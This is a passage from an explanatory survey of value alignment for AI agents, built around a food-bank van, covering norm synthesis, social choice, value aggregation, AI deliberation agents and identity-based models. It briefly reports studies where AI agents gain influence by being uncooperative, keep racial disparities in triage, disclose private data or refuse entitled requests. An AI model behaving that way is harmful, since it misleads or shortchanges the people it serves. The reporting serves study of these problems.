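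| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two values | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Worst-served value | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that maximised equality taxed everyone at between 20% and 35% and almost eliminated differences in wealth, but most of the evaders became the richest people in the society. Maximising the worst-served value avoided this. A designer who added the two values with equal weights would prefer the norms that maximised their product (total score 1.59) to the maximin norms (1.48). As with the van, it matters when the average is taken. Montes and Sierra averaged each value over the simulations and then took the lower one, and they point out that taking the lower value in each simulation before averaging would generally be a different search.

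The norms for fairness show the risk of searching with a narrow definition. They took 1% from the poorest fifth and gave it only 2% of the common fund, which kept evaders poor once they fell into that group. But the group has 40 people and there are only 10 evaders, so at least 30 people who had paid their taxes were stuck there too. The definition doesn't penalise this because it counts only where evaders end up.

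To measure how much each norm contributes to alignment, Montes and Sierra calculate its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The calculation adds the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in alignment when a given norm is added. Suppose inspections and fines have no effect on alignment separately but raise it by 0.6 together. Whichever is added second gets 0.6 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3.

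In the tax example, the four Shapley values for equality add up to 0.61, which equals the improvement over having no taxes or fines. The tax rates account for 0.50. Redistribution, detection and fines each contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 to fairness, and the tax rates only 0.19. A food bank could use the same calculation to find out whether its two-week limit or its reserve stock does more for equal treatment. But it shouldn't delete a norm just because the norm scores zero. The tax rates scored zero in the set of norms that maximised the product of both values, but Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm to that set sometimes lowers alignment, so a zero can result from helpful and harmful effects that cancel out.

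Researchers can avoid simulation by stating directly how far each norm promotes or demotes each value, as *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* describes. This is much quicker, but someone has to supply the numbers, and Montes and Sierra object that people usually do so without justification. They want evidence from a norm's outcomes.

### Policies that discriminate against the poor

Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, simulated the use of actual policies in four districts of Barcelona. The 100 simulated residents had profiles based on the city's demographic data. Each resident chose actions by a weighted sum of how well an action would satisfy each need, where a need's weight was its urgency multiplied by its importance. With help from organisations that work with homeless people, the researchers chose three policies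 that support poor people (unemployment benefit, a minimum income and housing for the homeless) and three that discriminate against them (fines for sleeping on the street or minor theft, prison for those who cannot pay, and eviction for bankruptcy). They simulated four months under all 64 combinations of these policies, ten times each.

Together, the three supportive policies lowered the Gini index by 18.8% compared with having none of the six policies, and the three discriminatory policies raised it by 20.8%. Unemployment benefit was the only policy that lowered the index on its own. Imprisonment for unpaid fines raised it the most on its own, by 18.3%. The most unequal combination included all three discriminatory policies and two supportive ones, minimum income and housing, so adding a supportive policy did not always lower the index.

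These results come from a simple model, which Aguilera and colleagues present as a proof of concept. Everyone obeys the rules, enforcement is perfect, and each policy directly adds or removes money, a home or freedom, so the results partly depend on how the researchers coded the policies. The choice of measure also matters, because a search that minimised the Gini index alone could reject a policy that gives everyone a home. Housing homeless people raised the index by about 3.5%, a change small enough that chance may explain some of it, but none of the people who went bankrupt under that policy were homeless. A later project, *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), proposes judging homelessness policies by whether they restore people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

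### Duties, rights and constraints

Someone who believes in a right to housing would say that the Gini index is the wrong kind of measure, because duties and rights are not quantities that an agent may trade for gains elsewhere. A food bank that refuses a family because of the family's religion wrongs them, even if the refusal leads to more meals for others.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) explains why rewards are poorly suited to representing duties. Rewards come in degrees, so they can represent how good an action is or how strong a reason is, but not a duty, because an action is either right or wrong. In a system that learns from rewards, calling an action "right" can only mean that it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early model by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether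 baking people a cake or killing them is ethical. In one of the model's states, killing three people earns the higher reward, so killing them is right by the model's own standard.

They also argue that reasons differ in kind and can't simply be added up as numbers. A person who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child has acted rightly but may still owe the friend an apology, because the promise still counts. A single total doesn't show that a promise was broken. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours keeping a separate reward for each objective so that trade-offs stay visible. A van agent that stores its scores this way could tell the dispatcher which district it passed over and why, and the dispatcher could make it up to the families later.

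Supporters of numerical methods can reply that constraints encode duties. The agent maximises its rewards only among policies that keep violations within a limit:

maximise average reward, subject to average violations ≤ d

If d is zero, no gain can justify a violation. For simple prohibitions, the designer can go further and remove the forbidden action, so that the van never has the option of refusing a family because of its religion. This answers much of the objection because a constraint, unlike a weight, doesn't let the agent break the rule for a large enough gain.

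Constraints still depend on numbers and definitions. If d is above zero, the limit holds only on average, and a few episodes can contain most of the harm. Someone must also define a violation in terms a machine can detect. Singh and colleagues had a rule about proportional force that counted any kill from more than five squares away as unprovoked, so an agent that defended itself against a distant archer broke the rule. And when outcomes are uncertain, nearly every action has some chance of breaking a rule. If a delivery van must never risk being late, it can't take on any deliveries, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

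Some systems replace the constraint with a penalty for violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats compliance with norms as a separate objective and adds it to the agent's main objective with a suitably chosen weight. A large enough weight can stop the agent from breaking a rule to do better on its main objective. But the agent will still break the rule once if that prevents two violations later. Many people who believe in duties would reject that. They think, for example, that a food bank must not turn away one family unjustly, even to stop another pantry from turning away two.

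Duties can also conflict, as when a flood leaves two districts past their two-week limit on the same day. The designer could rank the duties, visit the district with the greater need, or minimise the longest delay. Each option is another decision rule for competing claims, and the food bank should choose one before a flood.

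## Combining the values of people who disagree

The food bank can now score each plan on need and equal treatment, but its decision rule also requires weights, and community members disagree about them. Suppose 60 of 100 members put a weight of 0.9 on need and 0.1 on equal treatment, while the other 40 reverse those weights. A weighted sum then gives each plan a different value for each group.

| Plan | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average over all 100 |
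|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything to the hungriest district | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| B: a larger share to the hungriest district | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: the same load to every district | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| A and C alternately | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The food bank could combine the members' views by working out a single compromise value system, holding a vote on each decision, running a separate policy for each group, or asking people to deliberate.

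### One compromise value system

The simplest compromise is the average weight on need, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. With that weight, plan A scores 0.61, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0.49, so the van follows plan A. These scores match the last column of the table because, with weighted sums, scoring a plan by the average weights always gives the same result as averaging the members' own scores. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this fact to combine stakeholders' views on who should receive a donated heart. It adds that everyone's weights must be on a common scale. Otherwise, a member whose weights added up to 2 would count twice as much as one whose weights added up to 1.

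Averaging lets a large gain for one group offset a loss to another. Each day under plan A, the 40 get about a third as much value as the 60.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, describe a whole family of averages. Their method looks for the value system that is closest to everyone's, and a number p determines how it measures closeness. For the weight on need, it chooses the x that minimises

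[ Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where xᵢ is the weight that member i puts on need and wᵢ is that member's influence. Here every member has equal influence.

- With p = 1, the method adds up the distances. Moving x from 0.9 towards 0.1 brings it closer to 40 people and further from 60, so the answer is 0.9.
- With p = 2, it adds up the squared distances, which gives the ordinary average of 0.58.
- With p = ∞, only the largest distance matters, so the answer is 0.5, halfway between the groups.

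Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. The label "utilitarian" can be misleading, because p = 1 minimises the total distance from people's weights to the compromise. The weight that gives every plan its average score across the members is 0.58, which comes from p = 2. The weights from p = 1 and p = 2 both select plan A here.

The two extremes have opposite faults. With p = 1, a group of 51 could set the weight at 0.9 and the other 49 would have no effect. With p = ∞, the size and influence of a group make no difference, so one dissenter among 100 could pull the weight down to 0.5. If that person exaggerated and claimed to put no weight on need, the compromise would move to 0.45 and the van would switch to plan C.

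No weighted sum can rank plan B first, so none of these compromises selects it. Weights of 0.9 and 0.58 both select plan A, and a weight of 0.5 produces a tie between A and C. A food bank that wants a compromise plan should therefore compare what each plan is worth to each group, instead of looking for an intermediate weight. Choosing the plan whose worse-off group does best would select B, where that group gets 0.50, compared with 0.27 under A or C.

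People may also disagree about what a value means. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) have each person judge, from −1 to 1, how far doing or not doing an action promotes a value. The method first finds a consensus on these judgements and then a separate consensus on how much each value matters. Their example is respect at a funeral, where some cultures expect black clothes and others white. Averaging such judgements can badly misrepresent a group. If half of the group scored wearing black at 1 and the other half at −1, the average would be 0, which would mean that the colour didn't matter, even though everyone in the group thinks it does.

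The 2024 paper applies the method to a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy and to the European Values Study, a large survey of European citizens. Different settings of p produced different consensus value systems. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to the decision-maker, so the food bank would still have to defend its choice to the group it disadvantages.

### A vote on each decision

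Voting doesn't require numerical weights, because each member only has to rank the plans. The 60 rank them A, B, C and the 40 rank them C, B, A. If the food bank votes every morning, plan A wins 60 to 40 each time and the minority never gets its way.

When opinions are more varied, the winner can depend on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

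| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot, so X beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Because these preferences form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest majority (X over Y), and Y wins.

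Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has examined such problems since the 1950s. Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options. Suppose a rule must meet these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings.
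- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order X and Y. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Kenneth Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking follows one person's preferences regardless of what everyone else wants.

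Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out fair aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining rankings has to relax the independence condition, and many workable rules do. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that average numerical scores, because it applies only to rankings, but averaging assumes that a score of 0.83 means as much to one member as to another. Arrow asked what a rule can guarantee for every possible set of rankings, whereas the van's members have only two rankings between them, and majority voting combines these into the consistent order A, B, C. Their problem is a permanent minority, which the theorem doesn't address.

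If the independence condition is relaxed, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins. Under the Borda count, plan A gets 120 points from the van's 100 members, B gets 100 and C gets 80. Suppose someone adds plan B2, which is plan B with the stops in a slightly worse order, and every member ranks it just below B. With four plans, a first place is worth three points. B gets 200 points, A 180, C 120 and B2 100, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Whoever writes the list of plans could use this to decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues call such near-copies clones and expect them to be common when people choose between chatbot responses.

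Voters can also manipulate a result. In another of their examples, an evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would produce an average of 5, but by rating the response 0 the evaluator brings the average down to 4, closer to their own view. The median would be 6 either way. It is safe from this kind of manipulation, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

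Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers of language models already aggregate preferences, often without choosing a rule. A developer who fits one reward model to many people's comparisons of responses has combined their views, and some standard methods implicitly use the Borda count, whose result can change when near-identical options are added. They propose that a jury rank the responses and that developers combine the rankings by an openly chosen rule and train the model on the result. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and use it to simulate a vote by a representative population.

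They expect this to be fairer, to catch considerations that a narrow group would miss, and to win wider acceptance. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test these predictions. Work surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) has since strengthened part of the case by identifying conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of aggregation.

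### WeBuildAI: personal models that vote

Lee and colleagues built an aggregation system at 412 Food Rescue with the people who run, supply and use the service. In their framework, WeBuildAI, each participant builds a model of their views, and the models vote on every donation.

The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, but the families who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues described possible recipients using eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient, and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant spent about an hour choosing between pairs of recipients, and software fitted a weighted sum of the factors to those choices. Of the 15 participants who also wrote their own scoring rules and compared the two models, ten preferred the model learned from their choices and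 five preferred their own rules. One of the five kept his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He believed policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they suggested giving 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each controlled about 15% of the vote. The software shows a dispatcher the top 12 recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

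Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate around the recipient | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

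The fall in the Gini index is weak evidence about the participants' values, because choosing recipients at random would have lowered it further, to 32. The dispatchers' choices were uneven partly because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently, and any systematic method would have corrected that. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice would not favour them. The system also shortened the median trip, so the dispatchers' less equitable choices had not saved any distance. However, this was a test on past records, so it could not show whether volunteers would accept the new trips. When Lee and colleagues published the results, they planned to use the system in the field next.

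Building the models also showed people where they disagreed. A staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips found that many gave other factors as much weight. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food, but she still considered the combined algorithm fair.

Participants could influence only what the comparisons covered. A WeBuildAI participant choosing between two recipients could weigh poverty against travel time, but those comparisons gave them no way to propose paying drivers so that distance mattered less. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a study of school assignment algorithms, argues that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice.

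### Separate policies for separate groups

When a community contains distinct groups, an agent can keep a separate value system for each. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, describes a society's values using one shared grounding and several clusters of people, each with its own weights and policy.

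The method learns from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Each person says which sequence better promotes each value and which they prefer overall. The method assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall preferences, then adjusts the grounding and the weights to fit the answers better, and repeats both steps. At the same time, it learns a policy for each cluster and asks people to compare sequences that the current policies produce, because comparisons collected in advance may not cover the situations that the finished policies lead to.

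Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by three measures, which all depend on how often two rankings order a pair of sequences differently.

- **Coherence** is the share of pairs on which the common grounding agrees with people's own judgements about a value, averaged over everyone.
- **Representativeness** is the share of pairs on which a cluster's value system agrees with its members' overall preferences, also averaged over everyone.
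- **Conciseness** is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. If it is close to zero, the society probably has more clusters than it needs.

In the van example, a single value system with a weight of 0.58 ranks the plans A, B, C. This order matches the 60's ranking on every pair and the 40's on none, so its representativeness is 0.6. Using two clusters, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, raises representativeness to 1. Conciseness is also 1, because the two clusters rank every pair in opposite order. Real populations rarely divide this neatly, and adding clusters usually improves representativeness but lowers conciseness. The algorithm balances the two by minimising (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

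The tests used two simulated tasks. One was a version of the firefighting problem, with professionalism and proximity as its values. In the other, a car had to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). The figures are averages over ten runs, on comparisons not used in training.

| Result | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15, with 5 value systems | 28, with 14 value systems |
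| Clusters found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Coherence | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| Representativeness | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Conciseness | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An earlier version that learned only from comparisons collected in advance had a representativeness of 0.92 on the firefighting task and 0.77 on the car task. Asking about new sequences therefore helped, especially on the car task. But the low conciseness means that the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about one pair in 20. Some clusters with different weights also ended up with the same policy. In the firefighting task, only 47% of the cluster policies were exactly on the true Pareto front, though most of the others were close to it.

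The simulated people all shared the same true grounding, so the coherence of 0.75 for comfort reflects errors in learning. With real people, the same figure could mean they disagreed about what comfort is. A builder would have to compare answers within and between groups to distinguish disagreement from learning errors.

This method places everyone in a cluster whether or not they accept the cluster's value system. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* lets people state how far they will move from their own value system. Each person's agent repeatedly moves its position towards its neighbours' in a network, and drops a link when an agreement would exceed either side's limit. People with similar views therefore end up in the same group. Among the van's members, the halfway point between the two groups' weights on need is 0.4 from each. If each member would move by at most 0.3, no single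 weight would be acceptable to both groups, so they would form two agreements.

A concession is a greater loss to people when it involves a value they care about. In the paper's example, two friends both rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. The loss from moving the group's rating by one point is 1 / (1 − weight)², which is 6.25 for the first friend and about 2 for the second. On the same Dutch and European data that Lera-Leri and colleagues used, members who could form separate groups were substantially better off by this measure than under a single consensus. This is partly to be expected, because they don't have to concede as much.

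### When one decision binds everyone

Separate policies suit a navigation app, which can send two drivers along different roads. Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate policies to a group splitting up for dinner because it cannot agree on a restaurant. They point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate AI systems with different goals could conflict. The food bank has one van and one stock of food, so separate policies for its two clusters would produce incompatible instructions each morning.

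Clusters are still useful in that case because they show who loses. Plan A serves 40 members very badly. None of the members mildly prefers need, but a food bank that looked only at the average weight of 0.58 might believe that they do.

One solution is to take turns. If the van follows plans A and C equally often, both groups get 0.55, which is more than the 0.50 they would get from plan B. The 60 members may object that, as the larger group, they should get more turns. Following plan A on six days out of ten would give them 0.61 and the other 40 members 0.49. Either schedule lowers the average from the 0.61 that plan A would achieve every day, so the food bank has to decide how much of that average to give up to protect the minority. Turn-taking also suits only people who can wait, so plan B is safer if the groups judge each delivery separately.

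A budget can be divided in a similar way. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a system that citizens used to award cultural grants in Winterthur, Switzerland, in 2025. The system uses virtual budgets to allocate money in proportion to support, and gives participants voting receipts that show how their votes contributed to the result. If the food bank gave each of its 100 members an equal share of the month's fuel for deliveries, the 40 could fuel two-fifths of the trips, rather than none under majority voting.

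Neither method works for a decision that can't be divided or repeated, such as where to build a warehouse. One group may lose, and the food bank can then only choose a middle option, if there is one, or compensate the losers in another decision.

### Deliberation by people and their agents

The other procedures take people's values and the list of plans as fixed, but in a deliberation people may change their minds or suggest a new plan that serves both aims. If they still disagree at the end, they need one of the other procedures to decide.

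Deliberation takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a group. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI system drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion.

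In the main experiment, 746 American adults divided budgets among four priorities on AI safety topics such as privacy. Each person tried three procedures in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them in one, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. On longer questionnaires, sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. On the rating out of 10, it closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

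Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. But one felt the agent had been "steamrolled", and another felt they had no agency in the discussion. People also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them (13.9 percentage points on average) than when they took part themselves (15.4). Someone who sends an agent misses some of the arguments that might have changed their mind.

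Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured influence by how close the final budget was to the one the agent's person wanted. For example, if a person wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, a fifth of the money has moved and the similarity is 80 out of 100. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later in a round or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

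This is a serious problem for fairness because none of these advantages depends on having a better argument or more supporters. If the 40 told their agents to be stubborn and talkative, they could gain influence over the van's route until the 60 did the same. Designers could make all messages the same length, vary the speaking order and run every agent on the same model, but they cannot easily stop people from asking their agents to be less cooperative. In the survey, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

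The experiment also didn't test disagreement between real people, because each participant's discussion contained only AI agents. When Anthis and colleagues first asked agents to write policies in words, the agents agreed in the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a conflict. Quick agreement between agents may mean only that the wording is vague enough to suit everyone.

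Agreement can also leave an injustice in place. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) had groups of five AI agents debate how urgently patients needed treatment, in 20 combinations of model and discussion format. In 16 of the 20, the agents agreed more after debating, but the gap between their decisions for Black and white patients never closed, and it grew in 12.

Simulated people are also a poor substitute for real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the survey records of participants in a 2017 deliberation on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. The agents didn't reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how they changed, and debating didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reasoning alone. An agent that has just interviewed someone has better information than one built from old survey answers. Even so,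 a food bank whose agents interview its members should let those members read and correct what their agents argued before the van's route is final.

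## Giving an agent an identity that includes others

Once the members of a community have combined their values, the van's agent has goals to pursue for that community. Those values don't settle how much weight it should give to anyone else, such as a neighbouring food bank that runs short in the same week. Researchers on identity-aware agents address this by changing what counts as the agent's own interest, rather than writing a separate rule for each kind of help. The idea comes from studies of how people choose.

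### Identity in human choice

Economists represent what a person is trying to achieve with a utility function, which usually covers goods, money and time. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added the person's sense of self:

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Here aⱼ is person j's actions, a₋ⱼ is other people's actions and Iⱼ is j's self-image. Her self-image depends on the social categories in which she places herself and others, such as "woman" or "lawyer". It also depends on how well she matches the ideal for her categories, and on how far she and others follow the categories' prescriptions, the behaviour people expect of members.

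An identity that includes others explains some choices that otherwise look odd. Graduates tend to donate to their own university, even though another charity might do more good with the money. A volunteer driver may finish a late route because she sees herself as someone who doesn't leave families waiting.

Identity can also motivate harm. Akerlof and Kranton describe a study of a power plant where male coal handlers refused to train or help a female colleague. They suggest that a woman doing a "man's" job made the men feel less masculine. In their telephone survey about a similar case on a building site, 84% of respondents thought this explanation at least somewhat likely, but this shows only that people find it plausible. Experiments give stronger evidence. When researchers gave people arbitrary labels such as "odd" and "even", people favoured those with the same label, even when they chose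 anonymously and had nothing to gain.

### The logic of appropriateness

In Akerlof and Kranton's model, a person still picks the action with the highest utility. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen proposed a different account, the logic of appropriateness, in which people follow rules that fit their role. A person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what someone like them does in such a situation. March and Olsen write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow these rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

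A dispatcher who reasons this way sends the van to a family on a flooded road because that is what a food bank does, without first estimating meals per mile. But she may have several roles that conflict. March and Olsen (2005), in *Elaborating the "New Institutionalism"*, also warn that strong identification with one organisation or role can threaten the coherence of the larger system. For example, staff devoted to their own depot may hoard stock that the region needs.

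Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, turn both ways of deciding into lists of questions for an actor played by a language model. One list is March's three questions, and the other covers what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. They object to utility-based theories because the modeller has to supply the utilities, and small shifts in their order can change the result dramatically. In their theory, preferences come from the culture a person has absorbed. They defend the theory mainly as a simpler explanation of human behaviour, but that is not evidence that agents built this way would behave better.

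Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, tried both lists in simulated conversations where one actor tries to obtain another's private information. In one scenario, a farmer is planning an irrigation system with a consultant, who asks for his tax number. The farmer who used March's questions saw himself as a technical specialist, asked why the work required a tax number, and withheld it. The farmer who compared consequences gave the number as the quickest way to get a grant, although getting a grant was not part of the task. But the consultant gave different reasons in the two conversations, and Ebead and colleagues do not claim that either way of deciding protects privacy better.

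An actor's answer to "what kind of person am I?" also affected its behaviour. An actor with memories of trusting people gave out its bank account number while discussing weather data, and one with memories of checking requests refused. Sceptical actors sometimes refused people who were entitled to the information. A designer who uses March's questions therefore still has to decide what character to give the agent.

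### How Computational Transcendence works

Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022), in *Computational Transcendence*, keep the calculation of consequences but widen the self that benefits from them. Their model describes an agent's identity with three things:

- The **identity set** lists whatever the agent identifies with, and always includes the agent itself. Other members can be agents, groups or abstract concepts such as human rights.
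- The **semantic distance**, d, is how far the agent places each member of the set from itself. Its distance to itself is normally 0.
- The **elasticity**, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the agent extends its identity in general.

A member at distance d gets the weight γ^d. With an elasticity of 0.8, the weight is 1 at distance 0, 0.8 at distance 1 and 0.64 at distance 2. The agent's utility is the weighted average of everyone's payoffs:

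u = Σ γ^d(o) π(o) / Σ γ^d(o)

where π(o) is the payoff to member o and both sums run over the whole identity set.

Suppose the van's agent has a delivery slot that would provide 40 meals in its own districts or 60 in a neighbour's. If the neighbour is at distance 1, keeping the slot is worth 40 / 1.8 = 22.2 and giving it away is worth 0.8 × 60 / 1.8 = 26.7, so the agent gives it away. At distance 2, the neighbour's 60 meals count as only 38.4 before dividing by the sum of the weights, which is less than 40, so the agent keeps the slot. The division doesn't change either choice, because both options have the same divisor. It matters only when the designer adds another term to the utility, such as a bonus for doing what others do.

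Deshmukh and Srinivasa distinguish identifying with someone from a "rational association", which lasts only as long as it serves the agent's own interest. Their model also allows for selfless agents, which place themselves further away than they place others, but Deshmukh and Srinivasa did not study them.

### Values as part of an identity

An agent can measure the meals a neighbour receives, but it has no direct measure of a value such as frugality. *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment* (Sama, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a schema, a table that links each value to things the agent can measure. Each row holds the weights for one value, which add up to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a bus and a taxi.

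| Value | Cost | Time | Congestion | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugalism | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Idealism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Individualism | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pragmatism | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The schema is specific to one setting. An agent that chooses drinks could keep the same values and distances but would need a new schema, perhaps with packaging instead of carbon.

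In an invented example, the bus has utilities of 0.9 for cost, −0.4 for time, 0.5 for congestion and 0.6 for carbon, and the taxi has −0.6, 0.5, 1 and −0.2. Multiplying these utilities by the rows of the schema shows how well each option serves each value.

| Value | Distance | Bus | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Pragmatism | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Frugalism | 4 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
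| Idealism | 4 | 0.52 | −0.05 |

With an elasticity of 0.8, the four weights are 1, 0.8, 0.41 and 0.41. The bus scores 0.39 and the taxi 0.28, so the agent takes the bus. With an elasticity of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.06 and 0.06. The bus then scores 0.33 and the taxi 0.41, so the agent takes the taxi. The order of the agent's values is the same in both cases, but lowering the elasticity almost removes the two distant ones from the decision. A designer who adjusts elasticity to make an agent more or less generous may therefore also change which values determine its choices.

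### Idealists in taxis

Sama and colleagues simulated 500 agents in a random social network. They based travel times and prices on a route in Bangalore, where a taxi took 20 minutes on average and cost 300 units, and a bus took 47 minutes and cost 20. Every agent had an elasticity of 0.8 and started at a random distance between 0 and 4 from each value. After every ten trips, agents moved closer to the values their choices had served well and away from those their choices had served badly, until the distances settled.

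Taxis were chosen by 66.5% of the agents, although idealism was the most prominent value in the population and taxis emitted more carbon per passenger. Idealism was almost as strong among taxi users as among bus users, while frugalism and individualism differed much more between the two groups. Sama and colleagues suggest that the taxi's other advantages made up for its higher emissions. A value can therefore be close to an agent's identity and still have little influence on a particular choice, so an agent that explained its taxi ride by naming its closest value would mislead people.

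The initial distances had a lasting effect on where the population settled. This helps a designer who knows what the community values, but a poor initial guess may persist. The update rule is also a problem because it changes the agent's values to suit its experience. If the van's agent keeps choosing short routes, it may come to identify more with whatever short routes serve. An agent that represents a community should not revise the community's values this way without asking.

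Sama and colleagues also gave agents a reason to copy one another. They added a bonus to each option, equal to a conformity factor between 0 and 1 multiplied by the share of the agent's neighbours who chose that option. For example, the agent with an elasticity of 0.5 prefers the taxi by 0.41 to 0.33. If 60% of its neighbours take the bus, the rest take the taxi, and the conformity factor is 0.5, the bus gains 0.30 and the taxi 0.20. The agent then prefers the bus by 0.63 to 0.61, although its values haven't changed.

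As conformity increased in the simulation, agents more often made the same choice as those around them, and behaviour became more uniform. Populations that started closer to frugalism or individualism polarised faster. If several food banks ran agents like this, a small initial preference for one district could lead to most of the vans going there.

The simulation shows how the model behaves but not how people travel, because Sama and colleagues chose the values and the schema themselves and did not compare the results with real commuters. They say experts in the field should guide the design of a schema.

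### When cooperation pays

*The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* returns to identifying with other agents. Deshmukh and colleagues define responsibility as the extent to which an agent takes others' welfare into account, and judge it by how often agents cooperate. Trust, in their model, has a subjective part, which is the agent's elasticity, and an objective part, which is the distance it learns from experience. (Whether people trust an agent is a separate question.)

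The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Agent defects | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

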